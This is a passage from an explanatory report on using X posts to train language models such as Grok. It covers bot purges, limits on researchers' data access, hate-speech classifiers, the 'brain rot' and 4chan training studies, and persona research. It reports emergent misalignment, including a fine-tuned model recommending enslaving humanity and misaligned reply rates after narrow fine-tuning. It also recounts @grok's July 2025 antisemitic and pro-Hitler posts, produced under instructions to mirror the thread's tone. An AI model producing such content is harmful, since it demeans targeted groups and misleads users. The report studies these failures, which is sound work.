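After X revealed the locations, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1 percent less than they would have if they had followed the trend of the matching accounts. The drop was largest for accounts that X placed in Africa (29.2 percent) and Asia (24.4 percent). The average response to each post did not change noticeably. It seems that the disclosure discouraged some account holders but that their audiences either didn't notice or didn't care.

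### X's own figures

X told British MPs that it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024, mostly for spam and manipulation, according to The Daily Perspective's *X Claims Massive Purge of 800 Million Bot Accounts in 2024* (2026). The company said Russia was the state most active in attempting interference, followed by Iran and China.

The company has since announced several smaller purges. In October 2025 it reported removing 1.7 million bots spamming replies. On 9 April 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, Social Media Today reported. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts using chatbots to automate replies. Some of the spammers were using Grok, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. In August, TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described a network of about 200,000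 accounts, about 200 of which had posted anti-AI content.

These numbers are hard to compare. A total of 800 million suspensions a year is about 1,500 a minute, roughly seven times the other figure of 208 a minute. X may have slowed down, or the larger figure may include many accounts that it caught as soon as they signed up.

A suspension count also doesn't measure how many bots are left. If a spammer opens a new account whenever X closes one, the count keeps growing while the number of active bots stays the same. Some suspensions are mistakes. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises a WIRED report, describes how the April purge caught second accounts that people used privately, for example to follow adult content.

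SpaceX reports in its prospectus that about 1.3 billion accounts were active on X or Grok in the year to March 2026, and warns that the total may include fake, spam and bot accounts. It puts the two services' combined monthly users at about 550 million. The difference of about 750 million is not a count of bots, because the first figure covers a year and the second covers a month.

The difference between the yearly and monthly figures is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of bots. A person who logged in once last summer counts in the yearly figure but not in the monthly one, and people can have several accounts. The monthly figure may also include bots, because SpaceX counts registered users who open either service in a browser or app, which automated software can do too.

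Even the number of posts is uncertain. The prospectus's figure of 350 million a day, which may include AI-written posts, is well below the 500 million that X claimed in 2023. Social Media Today points out that 300 million of the earlier total were quotes and reposts, and that SpaceX has not published a similar breakdown of the new figure.

### How researchers lost access to the data

Twitter used to be one of the easiest large platforms to study. Academics could apply for free access to its application programming interface, or API, which let their software request posts in bulk. In February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access. That spring it began charging $5,000 a month for up to a million posts.

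Hickey and colleagues lost their access partway through their study, so they had to shrink the baseline sample from five windows a day to one and omit December 2022, when the data were incomplete. Collecting their full baseline sample of 17 million posts at the new price would have taken 17 months and cost $85,000.

Some researchers still obtain data, as Chuai and colleagues did for nearly five million posts and replies, but a long, regular record of hate speech across the platform is much harder to maintain. Hickey and colleagues' record ends five months before xAI launched Grok, so it cannot show what newer models might have learned from more recent posts.

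On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. The fine was the first under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives qualified researchers a right to study public data that may reveal risks to European society. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's terms barred these researchers from collecting public posts independently and that its formal application process added obstacles. The Commission also found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertising archive was inadequate.

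The fine was not a ruling on hate speech. When the Commission issued it, it was still examining X's handling of illegal content and manipulation in a wider investigation opened in December 2023.

X appealed, and called the Commission's investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement on the website of ADF International, a legal group that supports its case. In September 2026, the US government asked to join the case on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

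Under a plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping (collecting posts directly from the site). X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of its audit measures.

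### What classifiers get wrong

Even with better access, software that detects hate would still flag some harmless posts and miss some hateful ones. It may flag "He called me a [slur] on the bus", although the writer is reporting abuse. Hickey and colleagues found that most of their false alarms were posts condemning a slur, posts by people who had reclaimed one, or pornography. Classifiers also tend to wrongly label the dialects of minority communities as hateful.

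Hateful posts that use irony may get low scores because they can lack slurs and swear words, as in "What a charming street this was before those people arrived." Some extremists also use coded language to avoid detection, and they invent new terms as moderators learn the old ones.

Tonneau and colleagues tested several classifiers and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on their representative sample. None could find most of the hate without also flagging much harmless text. They often confused hate with ordinary swearing or with posts that quoted hateful language, and they performed especially poorly in non-European languages. The human annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hate.

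Errors like these affect a before-and-after comparison less, as long as they stay roughly constant. If a classifier always misses half the hateful posts, it can still detect a 50 percent rise. The comparison becomes less reliable if the language changes, for example because more people start quoting slurs to complain about them.

The classifiers' errors matter more to a developer cleaning training data. The classifiers were better at ranking posts than at sorting them into hateful and not hateful. A developer could remove about half of the hateful tweets by deleting the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores. But only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, so roughly 95 percent of the deleted tweets would not be. Many of those would be crude or aggressive, and the developer might want them removed anyway. Others would be posts by people describing abuse or writing in a dialect that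 the classifier had misread.

### What people post, what they see and what a model might learn from

The share of hateful posts among all posts on X differs from the share among the posts users see. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that a typical user would see one hateful tweet every two days in a chronological feed. They expect the rate to be higher in feeds that favour posts likely to provoke a reaction.

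The mix of posts in a training set can differ from what users see, because a post that nobody read can enter it and one that millions saw may appear only once. The developer's selection could also change the share of hateful posts. In Hickey and colleagues' samples, reposts made up 55 percent of the baseline sample but only 19 percent of the hateful one. Removing reposts would keep 81 percent of the hateful posts and 45 percent of the others, which would raise the share of hateful posts by a factor of about 1.8. Removing replies as well would leave about 43 percent of the hateful posts and 17 percent of the others, which would raise the factor to about 2.5.

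## Does training on posts like these make a model worse?

Training on posts like these can make a model worse. In the most direct experiment so far, researchers trained finished assistants further on short, popular tweets. The models became worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts, and some gave more dangerous answers to harmful requests. But further training on longer tweets or ordinary web pages caused some of the same damage, and the short, popular tweets did little extra harm to reasoning when they made up only a fifth of the training data. Toxic text early in training may even make a model's toxicity easier to remove later.

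### The "brain rot" experiment

"Brain rot" is slang for the harm that endless trivial content supposedly does to people's minds. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They used a public collection of a million tweets and defined junk in two ways.

Their first definition used engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 of these interactions.

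The second definition relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each tweet. It was instructed to label conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about perfect holidays as junk, and factual or carefully reasoned tweets as high quality. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

Each set of tweets was limited to about 1.2 million tokens because the collection had only that much text from long, less popular tweets. If X produces roughly 10.5 billion tokens of raw text a day, it produces that much about every ten seconds.

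The long tweets may also be an odd sample. Ordinary English has about four characters per token, so a full 280-character tweet is only about 70 tokens. A tweet with over 100 tokens probably contains several links, hashtags or user names. The paper dates the collection to 2010, when the limit was 140 characters, which makes such tweets even harder to explain. About a fifth of the control tweets were exact or near copies of others, compared with 6 percent of the junk. But GPT-4o-mini tended to rate longer tweets more highly, so the control set was probably still the better text overall.

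The researchers used Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. All four had already been post-trained as assistants. Each model went through continual pre-training on a set of tweets, with three passes through the set, and then instruction tuning on 5,000 example requests and responses. The instruction tuning was needed because the training on tweets had made the models less likely to follow instructions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the original models the same tuning.

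### What changed

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models, and the best-known figures come from it. The researchers gave it hard school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test and told it to think step by step. The second test, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines details in long passages, here about 4,000 tokens. To test safety, they gave it the harmful requests in AdvBench and had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, score how dangerous its responses were. Scores run up to 100, and lower is better on AdvBench.

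| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, less popular tweets (engagement control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets (engagement junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| High-quality tweets (quality control) | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Low-quality tweets (quality junk) | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
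| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

The model scored 15 points lower on ARC-Challenge when trained on short, popular tweets instead of long, less popular ones. Scores on some RULER tasks fell much further, from 83.7 to 52.3 for picking out the most common words in a long list and from 86.3 to 22.4 for tracking a value as it passes between variables.

The paper has two sets of figures for the engagement control. The control model scores 72.1 on ARC-Challenge and 68.0 on AdvBench in the first set, and 74.9 and 77.6 in the second. If these are two runs of the same experiment, chance alone can move the AdvBench safety score by about ten points. The gap between junk and control on AdvBench is then between 11 and 21 points, while the gap in reasoning is fairly stable.

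### Thought-skipping

Xing and colleagues examined the junk-trained model's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge and found that it had often answered without reasoning. Asked which of four objects conducts heat best, for example, it might write only "The answer is B," while the original model might explain conduction and consider each object before choosing.

The junk-trained model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini sorted these wrong answers and found no reasoning in 75 percent of them. In another 12 percent, the junk-trained model reasoned without a plan or skipped steps it had planned.

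Popularity seems to matter separately from length. Training on tens of thousands of very short tweets may teach a model to write short texts, but a model trained on short tweets regardless of popularity made 402 mistakes, and only 30 percent of those had no reasoning. In a comparison that ignored length, very popular tweets lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points relative to tweets with no interactions, while length alone lowered it by 10 points.

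The pattern was different for safety. Short tweets raised the AdvBench risk by 28.6 points relative to long ones, but popular tweets raised it by only 6.4 points relative to unpopular ones.

Nobody knows why training on popular tweets damages a model's reasoning. The short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than their controls, and scored higher for toxicity (0.052 against 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). Toxicity is unlikely to be the main reason, because the low-quality tweets scored 0.054 but did much less damage.

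Junk training may have weakened the model's habit of reasoning before it answers more than it reduced its knowledge. The training lowered its score by only 4.6 points relative to the control when it had to choose an answer without reasoning first, compared with 14.9 points when it was supposed to reason.

The researchers tried to stop the model from skipping its thinking without training it further. Asking it to criticise its own answers and try again reduced the skipping but led to more mistakes. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped its thinking about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so some of the improvement came from the stronger model's knowledge.

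More training also repaired the damage only partly. The team increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples and, separately, trained the damaged model on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets. The extra instruction tuning worked better. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge (20.0 before the repairs) and 9 points below it on RULER (22.9 before), and their AdvBench risk was 17.4 points higher (27.4 before).

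The experiment shows that a small amount of better text won't quickly undo the change. But two fairly weak attempts at repair are limited evidence for Xing and colleagues' conclusion that the damage had been "deeply internalized". The control model was also somewhat worse than the original, so part of the remaining gap was not caused by junk. And 50,000 generic examples are a poor substitute for the post-training that turned Llama 3 into an assistant.

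### How much of the damage came from the posts?

Training a finished assistant to continue any kind of text can weaken what it learned in post-training. Earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. This effect explains much of the table above.

The effect is clearest on AdvBench, where training on high-quality tweets raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8 and training on low-quality tweets raised it to 84.4. Training on tweets made the model much less safe, and under this definition of quality, it made almost no difference which tweets were used.

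The web pages, which came from a widely used collection of cleaned-up web text called C4, lowered the ARC-Challenge score to 66.6, almost the same score as with random tweets. So on this reasoning test, random tweets did no more harm than ordinary web text, and only the short, popular tweets were clearly worse.

Training on random tweets lowered RULER scores more than training on web pages did (76.4 versus 90.3). This makes sense, since a model that trains on fragments of a few dozen tokens gets little practice at connecting distant parts of a text. The gap is the study's best evidence that tweets as such are poor material for this kind of training. The random sample is also the closest to what a developer would get by collecting posts without selecting them.

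The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the choice of tweets. With a rate ten times higher, the control model scored 40.3 on RULER, while the junk-trained model scored 71.0 at the normal rate. With a rate ten times lower, the junk-trained model scored 87.6 and the control 91.9. The lower rate protected the model's scores, but the model also learned less from the tweets.

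The other models declined less than Llama. Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.3 on RULER when junk replaced the engagement control, and its AdvBench risk barely changed. Qwen3 4B lost 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge and less than one on RULER. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 20 points on RULER. Size doesn't reliably predict the decline, though, because Qwen3 4B did better than Llama, which is twice as large.

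The team also trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the engagement junk. Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They did not train a matching control, so there is no way to tell how much of that drop came from the junk.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, but a much larger study suggests that continual pre-training need not be so destructive. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) covers six open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, including a close relative of Llama 3 8B. They were trained on 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of recent educational web text, thousands of times as much new text as in the brain rot study, and then given standard post-training. The models updated their knowledge without what the paper's title calls "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities as a model learns new material. This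 study used better text and fuller post-training than the brain rot study, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of posts.

### The personality scores

The brain rot study measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire for language models. Junk training more than doubled Llama's narcissism score, from 21.9 for the engagement control to 47.0, and raised its psychopathy score from 39.7 to 75.7.

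The original model's scores make this harder to interpret. Before training on any tweets, Llama scored 33.5 for narcissism and 2.2 for psychopathy. If one takes the questionnaire at face value, training on the long, less popular tweets therefore made it less narcissistic and far more psychopathic. About half of the total rise in psychopathy occurred with no junk in the training data.

The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B's psychopathy score was 0.3 after training on the control tweets and 1.1 after training on junk tweets. Qwen3 4B's score started at 21.5, and every set of tweets, including the junk, brought it close to zero.

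A person's answers to a questionnaire like this may reflect stable tendencies, but a language model's answers can change because it processes the options less accurately or has lost some of the politeness it learned in post-training. The scores are a reason to check how the model behaves towards people in open conversation. Researchers do this when studying emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour much more widely.

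### What happens in a mixture

Developers rarely train on only one kind of text, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of junk and control tweets, keeping the total amount of text the same.

When junk was defined by engagement, scores fell as its share of the training data grew, though the first 20 percent did very little harm. The ARC-Challenge score was 72.1 with no junk, 71.2 with 20 percent, 69.3 with 50 percent, 64.1 with 80 percent and 57.2 with only junk. The RULER score was 89.7 with no junk and with 20 percent, then fell to 80.0 at 50 percent.

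Low-quality tweets were even easier to dilute with better ones. The model scored between 76.6 and 77.6 on ARC-Challenge whatever their share of the training mix, up to 80 percent, but dropped to 67.7 when it trained on nothing else.

The safety results are less clear. With 20 percent engagement junk, AdvBench risk was 68.6 in one set of figures, almost the same as the control, and 91.6 in the other, well above it. A small share of junk does little to the reasoning scores, but these results don't show that it is safe.

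These mixtures still consisted entirely of tweets. The most useful evidence on posts within a much broader corpus is older. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, changing one feature of the data at a time. One of their collections was the Pile, which combines 22 sources. They removed the sources they classed as social, about 1.2 percent of the data, and compared a model trained on the rest with one trained on the full Pile.

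Average question-answering performance and toxic output each rose by 0.4 percent, differences small enough that they could easily be chance. By contrast, removing books, about 7 percent of the data, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent and toxic output by 6.2 percent. Books contain a lot of swearing, sex and violence, but also a lot of well-written prose.

A large share of social text does not rule out a capable model either. Longpre and colleagues list the training data sources of well-known models up to early 2023, and half the data for PaLM, one of Google's strongest models in 2022, came from forums, social media and other conversations. There was no matching version of PaLM trained without that text, so the model might have been even better without it. But a developer with good filters and enough other material could evidently train a successful model on a lot of online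 conversation.

### When toxic text is useful

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model with six billion parameters on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the board, where it wrote thousands of posts in the same abusive style. It also scored slightly higher than the original model on a benchmark of common misconceptions. The project was a stunt with no control group, but it showed that a model can thoroughly absorb a forum's style without scoring lower on a standard test.

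Longpre and colleagues scored web pages for toxicity with Google's Perspective classifier and removed pages above various thresholds before training. Strict filtering produced the models that were least likely to write toxic text but also worst at recognising it, which matters if a platform wants to use the model as a moderator.

Removing the most toxic 24 percent of the pages also lowered performance on unrelated question answering, by 2.0 percent on average. The researchers note that the models had less text to learn from, but that can't fully explain the drop, because removing a similar amount of low-quality text improved performance by 1.2 percent.

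In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge toxic data by its effect on the finished assistant, not on the raw model. They trained several versions of OLMo, an open model with a billion parameters. Every version was trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, to which they added varying amounts of posts from the same 4chan board, from zero to 25 percent of the data in steps of 5 percent.

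The raw models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan grew, but they also became easier to correct. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the models continued prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

| Correction | Clean web text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
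| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) while it writes. The researchers first ran toxic and harmless texts through the model and found the directions in its activations that best separated the two. Then, as the model wrote, they pushed its activations towards the harmless side.

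The proposed explanation is geometric. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is about 0.43.

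In a toy model, the directions for patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped most with other directions, and adding more examples separated them. The same could happen with toxicity. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for abuse may overlap with those for anger, slang or minority groups, so steering away from abuse also disturbs the others. Training on more abuse can help the model distinguish it from them. The OLMo results fit this account, although the difference was small. Simple classifiers reading the model's activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when a quarter of the data came from 4chan.

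Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan data. Weak steering did very little damage, and it brought the toxicity of the model trained with 4chan data below what strong steering achieved on the model trained without it. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data and shrank beyond that.

The models were also very weak, scoring 31 to 33 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent. A loss of advanced ability would be hard to see in such low scores. Li and colleagues say that practitioners should find the right proportion by testing, and they leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

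That last limit is important for X. A model can learn to recognise abuse by its tone and then avoid it, but false claims often have no recognisable tone. "Harbour Street bridge is closed, crews found a crack" reads the same whether or not the crack exists. Nothing in the 4chan experiment suggests that training on rumours makes a model better at spotting them.

The brain rot and 4chan results are more compatible than they look. Li and colleagues trained a model on the bad text first and corrected it afterwards. Xing and colleagues started with corrected models, trained them on tweets and then applied a light repair. In both cases, a model just trained on unpleasant text tended to behave worse until the researchers intervened. Pre-training on posts therefore makes the developer more dependent on good post-training.

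### Political slant without hate

Even if a developer removed every hateful post, the remaining posts could still give a model a political leaning. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They used a classifier to remove hateful passages from Reddit and news text, then continued training each model on left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text from one of the two sources. Finally, they had the models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

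The models' political leanings generally shifted toward those of their training text. Training on Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Left-leaning Reddit forums caused the largest change, moving the score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the shifts were much smaller, and Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's existing leaning is hard to change.

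The method is dated. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers inferred its views from whether it rated words like "agree" or "disagree" as more likely to fill a blank. A modern assistant's answers also depend heavily on post-training and instructions. Still, the experiment is a useful warning that toxicity scores would miss this kind of influence.

### What carries over to a frontier model

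The brain rot result would apply most directly if a developer took a finished assistant, trained it on posts alone and then gave it only light post-training. xAI isn't known to have done this. It has confirmed using X posts in pre-training but hasn't confirmed using them in later training. A company that refreshed a model every month with the latest posts would come closer to the experiment, and would have good reason to mix in other text and keep the learning rate low.

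Mixing posts into a larger pre-training corpus looks unlikely to cause a general collapse in reasoning. Llama's reasoning barely changed when a fifth of the training mix was junk tweets, even though the rest was also tweets. The amount of outright hate would also be small. If X supplied a tenth of a corpus and 0.3 percent of that text were hateful, hateful posts would make up about 0.03 percent of the corpus. That is hundreds of times less than the 10 percent share of 4chan data in OLMo's training, and too little to expect the benefit that Li and colleagues found.

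Which posts the developer uses could matter more than how many. Short, popular tweets did the most harm in the brain rot study. If the results hold for larger models, ranking training posts by likes would be a mistake, even though likes may help decide what to show people.

Larger models are not necessarily more robust. Longpre and colleagues found that a mismatch in age between the training text and the test questions hurt their models with 1.5 billion parameters more than those with 20 million, apparently because the larger models had learned finer details of the period their text came from. A frontier model could likewise pick up subtler patterns from posts than any of these small models did.

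Average scores can also hide damage in a particular subject. When Longpre and colleagues removed PubMed, a database of medical research, from a model's training data, its average score on question answering fell by only 1.2 percent, but its score on biomedical questions fell by 5.8 percent. Even if X is a small part of Grok's training text, it may supply most of the text about a minor politician, an online feud or a rumour that newspapers never covered. School science questions would not show whether the model had learned those subjects badly.

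## Is the assistant's persona learned from posts or set by instructions?

Posts and instructions both shape the assistant's persona, at different stages. A model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, post-training makes one of them the default, and instructions or a conversation can bring out another. When @grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the most likely trigger was a change in its instructions combined with what users were posting, but its training must have left it able to write such things and too ready to do so. The first version of Grok leaned left, and recent tests give conflicting results about where it stands now, so its politics don't simply follow from X.

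### How a model gets a character

To predict how a forum argument will continue, a model has to imitate the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases a theory of AI assistants on this idea, treating the default persona, called the Assistant, as one of the many real and fictional characters that a model learns to simulate. On this view, someone chatting with Grok is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

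On this theory, every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 99 percent weight to a polite assistant and 1 percent to a contemptuous one. The polite character would write a certain insult in one of every 1,000 replies, and the contemptuous one in one of every five. If the next training example contains that insult, the odds become (0.01 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.001), or about 2 to 1 in favour of the contemptuous character. Real models don't do this calculation, and one example moves them far less, but the calculation shows how a little bad behaviour in the training data could change a whole persona.

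If the user had asked for an insult, each character might have written this one once in five replies, and the example would favour neither.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some support for it by describing a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its default persona. The model's position along this direction is "somewhat fragile". Users can deliberately push a model away from the default persona, and some ordinary conversations do so by accident.

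### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also began to recommend enslaving humanity, a broad change they called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When researchers rewrote the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the emergent misalignment disappeared, even though the code was the same.

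In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on 5,400 sound answers about medicine, law or security, and other copies on subtly harmful ones. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model judge the replies. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most one reply in 240 for those trained on sound answers.

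Larger models are vulnerable too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions draw out much worse answers than others, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning help predict which ones.

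The bad character seems to exist in the model before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many thousands of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable theme. Among the model's pre-training documents, quotations from morally dubious characters activated the "toxic persona" feature most strongly.

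Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models and tested whether they cause the behaviour. In Google's Gemma 3, one feature is active when users ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Amplifying it in a well-behaved copy made 62 percent of the replies misaligned, almost twice as many as any of the harmful training did. Amplifying a feature for polite uncertainty in a badly behaved copy of Gemma 2 cut its misaligned replies from 27.5 percent to 1.25 percent.

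### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are a simpler way to track a trait. A developer describes the trait in words, such as "sycophantic", and software generates instructions that encourage or discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

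*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Here *h* stands for the model's activations at one of its layers. Developers measure the trait in a new answer by calculating how far that answer's activations lie along *v*. They can also steer a model with *v*, much as Li and colleagues did with toxicity.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, also used it to flag training data before it was used. They compared the responses in a dataset with the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the dataset's responses lie much further along the vector for malice, training on them will probably make the model more malicious. In principle, xAI could use this comparison to check posts or conversations from X for contempt or flattery, even in examples that contain no slurs and would pass a toxicity filter.

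*Story Imprinting* (2026) reviews later work that found that related directions emerge early in pre-training and still work after post-training. These findings fit the idea that post-training mostly selects from characters the model already has.

### Can posts alone change the persona?

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found tales of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery. Many of the documents were blogs and opinion posts on political or morally charged subjects, so a model could plausibly learn the same characters from posts on X.

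However, the models could learn a character without adopting it. The team paired 1,000 of these documents with suitable user prompts, lightly cleaned them up and fine-tuned models on them. At most 4.6 percent of replies were misaligned, and about a third of the replies in that run were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4 percent of Gemma 3's replies were misaligned, and fewer were incoherent. With questions and answers based on random documents, only 4.0 percent were misaligned under the same settings, so the themes mattered as well as the format.

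Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant's role, rather than teach it a new one. If so, pre-training on X posts could teach Grok to imitate a troll without making it behave like one by default. The greater risk would be fine-tuning on examples in which an assistant answers like a troll. Conversations with @grok already have a question-and-answer form, and according to X's help page, xAI may fine-tune on them.

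The experiment can't settle the question for Grok because the team fine-tuned finished assistants on small datasets rather than adding the documents to pre-training. The team also couldn't tell whether the synthetic examples worked because of their format or because a model had written them.

Assistants can also learn traits from text that isn't in question-and-answer format. In *Story Imprinting*, assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about people took on traits of the characters they resembled. By the same logic, a knowledgeable X user who patiently answers questions while sneering at immigrants might influence an assistant more than an obvious troll does. This is a guess based on results from fiction, and nobody appears to have tested it on posts.

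Developers could try to establish the persona during pre-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding short moral reflections to ordinary pre-training documents. The reflections are all in the voice of one character with a written set of values. Post-training would then tie the assistant to that character, so that it depends less on personas found on X or elsewhere on the web.

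### What @grok did in July 2025

On 21 June 2025, Musk asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not known whether xAI trained on any of these replies.

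On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved @grok "significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added two instructions to the bot's published system prompt. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The other was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

The worst posts came on Tuesday, 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". @grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames and the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler and, when asked why, described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein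 3D.

At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, @grok began disowning the posts. That evening, its account announced that xAI was removing them and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. xAI also temporarily took the bot offline and deleted the "politically incorrect" line. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launched Grok 4 to replace Grok 3, as already planned.

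xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a fuller explanation in a series of posts on X. Late on 7 July, it said, an update to the code that feeds the bot had brought back a set of old instructions by mistake. They told @grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct. They also told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said it had identified these lines by experimenting with the instructions.

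According to xAI, the old instructions were active for about 16 hours and made @grok follow the posts already in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused. xAI said the underlying language model did not cause the behavior. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

### Training data, instructions or the thread?

Training data help explain what @grok wrote, because a model is unlikely to use "every damn time" as an antisemitic joke unless its training data included the joke. But the joke is common on the web, so Grok could have learned it without posts from X, and xAI has not confirmed that it pre-trained Grok 3 on those posts. If hateful training data were the whole explanation, the trouble should have built up as xAI trained new versions, appeared in Grok's separate app, and continued until xAI retrained or replaced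 the model. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* also pointed out that a gradual change in X's users wouldn't explain a sudden change in Grok after one update.

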